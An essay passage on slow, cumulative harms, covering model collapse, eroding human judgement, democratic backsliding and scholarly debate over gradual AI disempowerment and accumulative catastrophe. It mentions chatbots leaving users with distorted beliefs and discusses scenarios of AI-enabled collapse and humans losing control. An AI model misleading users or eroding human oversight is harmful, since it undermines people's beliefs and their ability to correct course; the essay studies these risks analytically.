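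The best-known warning about polluted sources came in 2024, when Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that AI models degrade when each generation trains on the output of the one before, losing rare cases first. Their experiments mostly discarded the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues soon found that the decline largely stops if developers keep the original data and add AI-generated text to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data each generation makes the error after ten generations ten times as large as after the first. If the data accumulate instead, the error never exceeds about 1.6 times its first-generation level.

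Models have kept improving since then even though developers now train them on a lot of AI-generated text, so general collapse no longer looks likely. Human knowledge may similarly depend on original sources. People can correct errors in summaries as long as they keep the original measurements, documents and recordings and can tell them apart from later summaries.

### Noticing a decline in judgement

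Unlike pollution in a lake, a decline in people's judgement can become harder to detect as it worsens, because they rely partly on their judgement to detect it. People must notice a harm before they can apply a survivability criterion to it, and the evidence suggests they often don't. Most of the Claude users who appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs went on believing them. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually sees nothing unusual at the time.

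Surveys of how well-informed people feel, or how satisfied they are with AI, give poor warning of slow harm to beliefs and skills. In the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. Researchers need tests with answers established independently of AI, such as questions about public records or forecasts that can later be checked. They also need to repeat the same tests for years, with some participants working without AI.

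Finding a comparison group of people who don't use AI will become harder as its use spreads. Kehoe mistook the lead levels in farmers and factory workers for natural ones because nearly everyone had been exposed. ChatGPT alone already had more than 800 million weekly users when Sharma and colleagues wrote. Researchers can still pay a random group to give up AI for several months, as they have done with social media. That would reveal effects that fade soon after people stop using AI, but not skills they never learned or errors already in the sources they read. Detecting those requires records from before AI use became common, which researchers can no longer collect for most adults in rich countries.

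Even if researchers could measure the harm clearly, repairing it would still be a problem. Corrections worked in the conspiracy experiments, but the researchers already knew which claims were false and could reach everyone who had heard them. Outside an experiment, people who need a correction may ask the chatbot that misled them whether to believe the correction.

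## The gradual erosion of institutions

Courts, newspapers and elections can catch mistakes that individuals miss, but governments can wear these institutions down over years. Political scientists have studied many such cases. Some writers on AI fear a similar decline that nobody intends. They rely mostly on scenarios, so the historical cases are a useful check on their arguments.

### Dismantling a democracy by lawful steps

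During the Cold War, soldiers often ended democracies overnight. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) found that coups and blatant election-day fraud had since become rarer, while slower methods had spread. One of these is "executive aggrandizement", in which an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one at a time. Each change goes through a vote, a referendum or a lawful decree, so the leader can present it as the will of the people.

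Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won Turkey's 2002 election. A 2004 revision of the penal code let prosecutors charge journalists for discussing subjects the state considered controversial. In 2010 voters approved constitutional changes that let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more power over the body that appoints and disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

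In Ecuador, 82% of voters backed President Rafael Correa's 2007 proposal for an assembly to write a new constitution. The assembly then sent Congress into permanent recess and made laws itself. By 2013 Correa's party held 73% of the seats in the legislature, and its strongest rival held less than 9%. New rules for licensing parties and drawing districts had helped, but so had a sharp fall in poverty.

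Bermeo explains why opponents find gradual changes to institutions hard to stop. Rules about electoral districts or judicial appointments are too technical to provoke mass protests, and leaders can dismiss protesting judges and journalists as special interests. Established democracies also change these rules routinely, so a bad purpose is hard to prove. Some of the weakened institutions had also been protecting corrupt politicians. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard (2021) drew on 16 cases and likewise concluded that incremental abuses divide and disorient the opposition.

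Each step can also make the next one easier. According to Political Violence at Glance's *The Anatomy of Backsliding*, this happened in Hungary after Viktor Orbán won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and used parliament to weaken the courts and the press. A government that has appointed the constitutional judges has also chosen who will review its next law. Backsliding is worse than the loss of the marshes in this respect, because filling one tract did not reduce a town's power to protect the next.

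### Expert ratings and election results

V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate countries' political systems. From these ratings, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 that were becoming more democratic. In 2005 the figures were 12 and 27.

The size of the decline depends on whether researchers weight countries by population. On V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1, the unweighted average has fallen 10% from its 2012 peak and is back at its 1995 level. The population-weighted average has fallen 30% and is back at its 1978 level. Our World in Data reports that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of that drop, so a dispute about how to classify India can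 change the global trend.

In 2024 Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, challenged the evidence for a worldwide decline. They looked for facts that any qualified observer would record in the same way, and found little change over the previous decade:

- Ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and the winners' share of the vote had fallen slightly if anything.
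- Constitutional limits on leaders were as strong as before, and leaders did not evade term limits more often.
- Governments had jailed more journalists since the early 2000s, but fewer journalists had been killed for their work.

Little and Meng suspect that some of the decline in the ratings comes from changes in the experts' standards. V-Dem usually has five to ten people rate each item, and they often disagree. Its statistical model corrects for experts who are always harsh or lenient, but assumes that their standards stay the same over time. If years of alarming news have made everyone harsher, the model will record a decline that did not happen. Little and Meng also accept another explanation, that leaders have switched to subtler methods which their own indicators miss.

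In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, a reply for Freedom House, which publishes its own ratings, Gorokhovskaia (2024) disputed the charge of bias and pointed out that the organisation rates civil liberties as well as elections. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable facts to predict what the ratings should be, and found a decline that began later and was smaller than some of the ratings suggest. The average level of democracy had either stayed the same or fallen modestly. Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, say that all sides agree backsliding is happening in at least some countries.

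Election results would be slow to reveal a decline of the size that V-Dem reports. Suppose countries hold 500 national elections in ten years and ruling parties normally lose a third of them, about 167. Nord and colleagues count 15 countries, 8% of the total, where democracy has broken down during a decline that is still under way. If ruling parties in 8% of countries became unbeatable for the whole decade, the number of defeats would fall to about 153, but chance alone would typically move it by about 10. The steady rate of defeats is therefore good evidence against a worldwide collapse, but weak evidence against breakdowns in a dozen or so countries.

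Expert ratings can be slow too. V-Dem added Cambodia to its list of declining countries only in 2025, although it dates the start of the decline to 2015. The delay arose because no single year's change was large enough to stand out. V-Dem uses a high threshold to avoid false alarms, which is sensible for research but makes the list a poor early warning.

### How often countries turn back

V-Dem's researchers call a decline in democracy a "U-turn" if it stops and gives way to improvement within five years. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and three co-authors, 2025) identifies 102 U-turns since 1900. About half of all declines ended this way, as did 73% of those in the last 30 years. In roughly nine out of ten U-turns, democracy returned to its earlier level or rose above it.

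Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, objected that in most of the recent recoveries they examined, democracy began to decline again within about five years. Both findings can be true. If three-quarters of declines are reversed but half of those recoveries fail, only 37.5% of declines lead to a lasting recovery. In the newer report, Nord and colleagues also describe Zambia as an example of how fragile a U-turn can be. They list 20 countries that are now declining soon after a period of democratisation. Of these, 14 were democracies at some point during the episode, and only four still are.

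They also report that 28 of the 44 declining countries were democracies when the decline began, and that 15 of those no longer are. This does not mean that a declining democracy has a 54% chance of breaking down, because the list leaves out countries whose decline has ended, whether because democracy held, as in South Korea, or because a stable autocracy replaced it, as in Russia. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies also joined the list only in the last two years, so their declines may have further to go.

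The reasons for recovery matter as much as the rate. *Democracy in Trouble* compares democracies that survived an attack by their own leaders with similar ones that did not. The leaders used much the same tactics in both groups, but in the surviving democracies they made serious mistakes, such as major policy blunders, and lost office. Those countries could still remove a leader who blundered, but they might not have recovered from a more careful one.

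Bermeo thought in 2015 that gradual backsliding was easier to reverse than a coup, because power can be "clawed back" while some electoral competition remains, and she cited Ecuador and Venezuela as hopeful examples. In Ecuador, Correa did leave office in 2017, and voters restored term limits the next year. In Venezuela, the opposition had just won two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. Before the new members took their seats, the old legislature put government allies on the supreme court, which then struck down most of the laws the opposition passed. By 2025 Venezuela was among the lowest-rated countries in the world. The 2015 election changed very little, though it would have counted as a defeat for the ruling party in Little and Meng's data.

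### A weakened system and a modest trigger

Kasirzadeh argues that AI could damage society in a similar piecemeal way. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken political, economic and military systems over time. Because these systems depend on one another, trouble in one spreads to the rest and makes them less able to recover, until an event they would once have withstood causes a permanent collapse. An accumulative catastrophe has many sources, each affecting only part of society, whereas a decisive one has a single source, such as a superintelligent system that can reach almost everything at once.

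Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible, and constant surveillance discourages dissent. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

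The scenario shows how one kind of damage could worsen another, but its trigger, an attack that blacks out three continents, would be a disaster even for a society with healthy institutions. The case for accumulation would be stronger if the final event were one that societies have often survived, such as an ordinary recession or a disputed election.

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh calls Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks "aggregative" and compares them to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were few failures to alarm regulators until the whole system was too weak to absorb a shock.

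Suppose ten banks each hold 10 units of spare cash and lend to one another freely. Once a year, one bank loses 30 units, and the system survives if the ten banks together hold at least that much. For simplicity, assume they make up the loss before the next year. If each bank reduces its reserve by 1 unit a year, the system survives for seven years and fails in the eighth. The seven years of survival would give a regulator no warning, but a stress test, which calculates what a larger loss would do, could. A test with a loss of 60 units would show a failure in the fifth year, three years before the real one.

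Vredenburgh's example is a problem for people who expect a serious accident to persuade governments to restrict AI. Such an accident may come early enough to help prevent some decisive risks. But an interconnected system can absorb accidents until it is close to failing, so the first accident bad enough to persuade governments may also destroy the system.

Caution about each decision will not solve the problem either. The precautionary principle advises against actions with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Deploying one more AI system in a hospital or a tax office usually has a clear benefit and adds very little risk, so the principle allows it. The principle might forbid all such deployments if officials assessed them together, but it gives them no basis for choosing between the two approaches. Vredenburgh notes that decisive risks can also build up in this way, so both kinds of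 risk may need a cumulative limit.

### If institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a decline that could happen without any accident or attack. The paper argues that large institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need human work and cooperation to function. If AI replaces that work, people lose influence even if nobody tries to take it from them and every AI system does what its owner asks.

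- *Economy.* For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to workers, and household spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people both as staff and as customers. If AI does most of the work, wages stop giving people that power.
- *States.* Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need has encouraged them to educate people and give them political rights, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would depend much less on public consent.
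- *Culture.* Ideas need people to spread them, which limits how harmful an ideology can become before it ruins the community that holds it. AI systems could create and spread ideas without any such limit.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to protect the other institutions shifts the burden onto the state. If it taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would have money, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Similarly, a state that regulated AI-made media to protect public debate would gain power over what people hear. Companies that profit from AI, meanwhile, can spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising, which helps them replace more workers and increases their profits again.

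The best historical evidence for this argument comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is one exception, since it has enormous oil revenues and is among the three highest-rated countries in V-Dem's data. It was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast some of the conditions that helped to create them. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so it has never faced the full loss of dependence on its citizens that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

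### Whether people would notice and resist

One objection is that people would see this happening and stop it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both AI scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

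Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The EU protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government keeps tighter control over companies and public debate. AI could therefore spread at different speeds, and some countries might reverse course while others did not. If enough people come to believe that AI is about to take over, their reaction might also change its development before any takeover happens. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

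Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that people may notice the problem but still fail to coordinate, because a company that keeps human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back fears falling behind its rivals. They also expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest.

The dispute is largely about timing. The Hollywood writers had bargaining power because the studios still needed their scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance is strongest while employers and governments still need people, and weakens as that need disappears. Jedlička is right that the scenarios include too little about organised resistance in the early period, when it could change the outcome. But the record of backsliding shows that resistance can be late and divided when each step looks minor. Jedlička accepts that disempowerment could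 continue for a long time before unrest breaks out, and that control could still be lost permanently.

Another objection is that slow harm, however bad, is not existential, because humanity has recovered from many societal collapses. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains. This is a good argument that a collapse could spread everywhere, but not that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

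Kulveit and colleagues have a better argument for permanence, because the harm they describe removes the means of recovery. After most past collapses, the survivors could farm, trade and fight for themselves, and any new ruler needed them. People whose work nobody needed, and whose government could suppress any revolt with machines, would have no obvious way to regain control. But this requires AI that can replace people in nearly every important role, including repairing its own equipment and guarding its own power stations. Until then, people would still be needed for some of this work, so they would keep some chance of recovery.

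### Before the last way back closes

Neither the political record nor the AI scenarios provide an exact point at which reversal becomes impossible. Kasirzadeh leaves the setting of critical thresholds to later work, and a low V-Dem score is not a threshold either, since countries have recovered from low scores. It is more useful to ask how many ways of changing course remain. Suppose people can do so through an election, a court ruling, a mass strike or a refusal by soldiers to obey, and that each would succeed with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

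| Ways that remain | Each has a 50% chance | Each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 59% |
| 3 | 88% | 49% |
| 2 | 75% | 36% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

In the first column, closing one of the four ways out lowers the chance of recovery by only six percentage points, while closing the last lowers it by fifty. A government that closes them one at a time therefore seems to do little damage at first. The second column is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, which is that AI weakens all four together. The chance of recovery then falls from 94% to 59% before any has closed. Both columns are probably too optimistic because the ways out are not independent of each other. In Venezuela, for example, the court cancelled out the effect of the election.

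For governments, researchers could record when each of these ways to reverse a decline last worked. When did the government last lose an important case and obey the ruling? If the opposition won the next election, how many years would it need to replace a majority of the senior judges? Has a party that recently won an election been able to pass laws and carry them out? These questions have fairly objective answers, so they avoid much of the dispute about expert ratings. The answers can also worsen while ruling parties still lose elections as often as before. They also help researchers interpret a sudden fall in the ratings. Nord and colleagues found that the United States declined in 2025 at a speed usually seen only in coups, but its elections remained largely unaffected. If the winners of those elections can still govern, an important way to reverse the decline remains open.

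For AI, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of income that goes to workers, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the share of popular media that people create. These are useful measures of how much people have handed over to AI, but not of whether they could take it back. The share of government revenue from wage taxes would come closer to measuring how much the state depends on its citizens. To measure reversibility directly, governments could adapt the stress tests used for banks and have a tax office or a court work for a week without its AI systems. If the staff could not do it, the office would need to retrain people or keep more of them. It should repeat the test every year, because staff leave and skills can fade.
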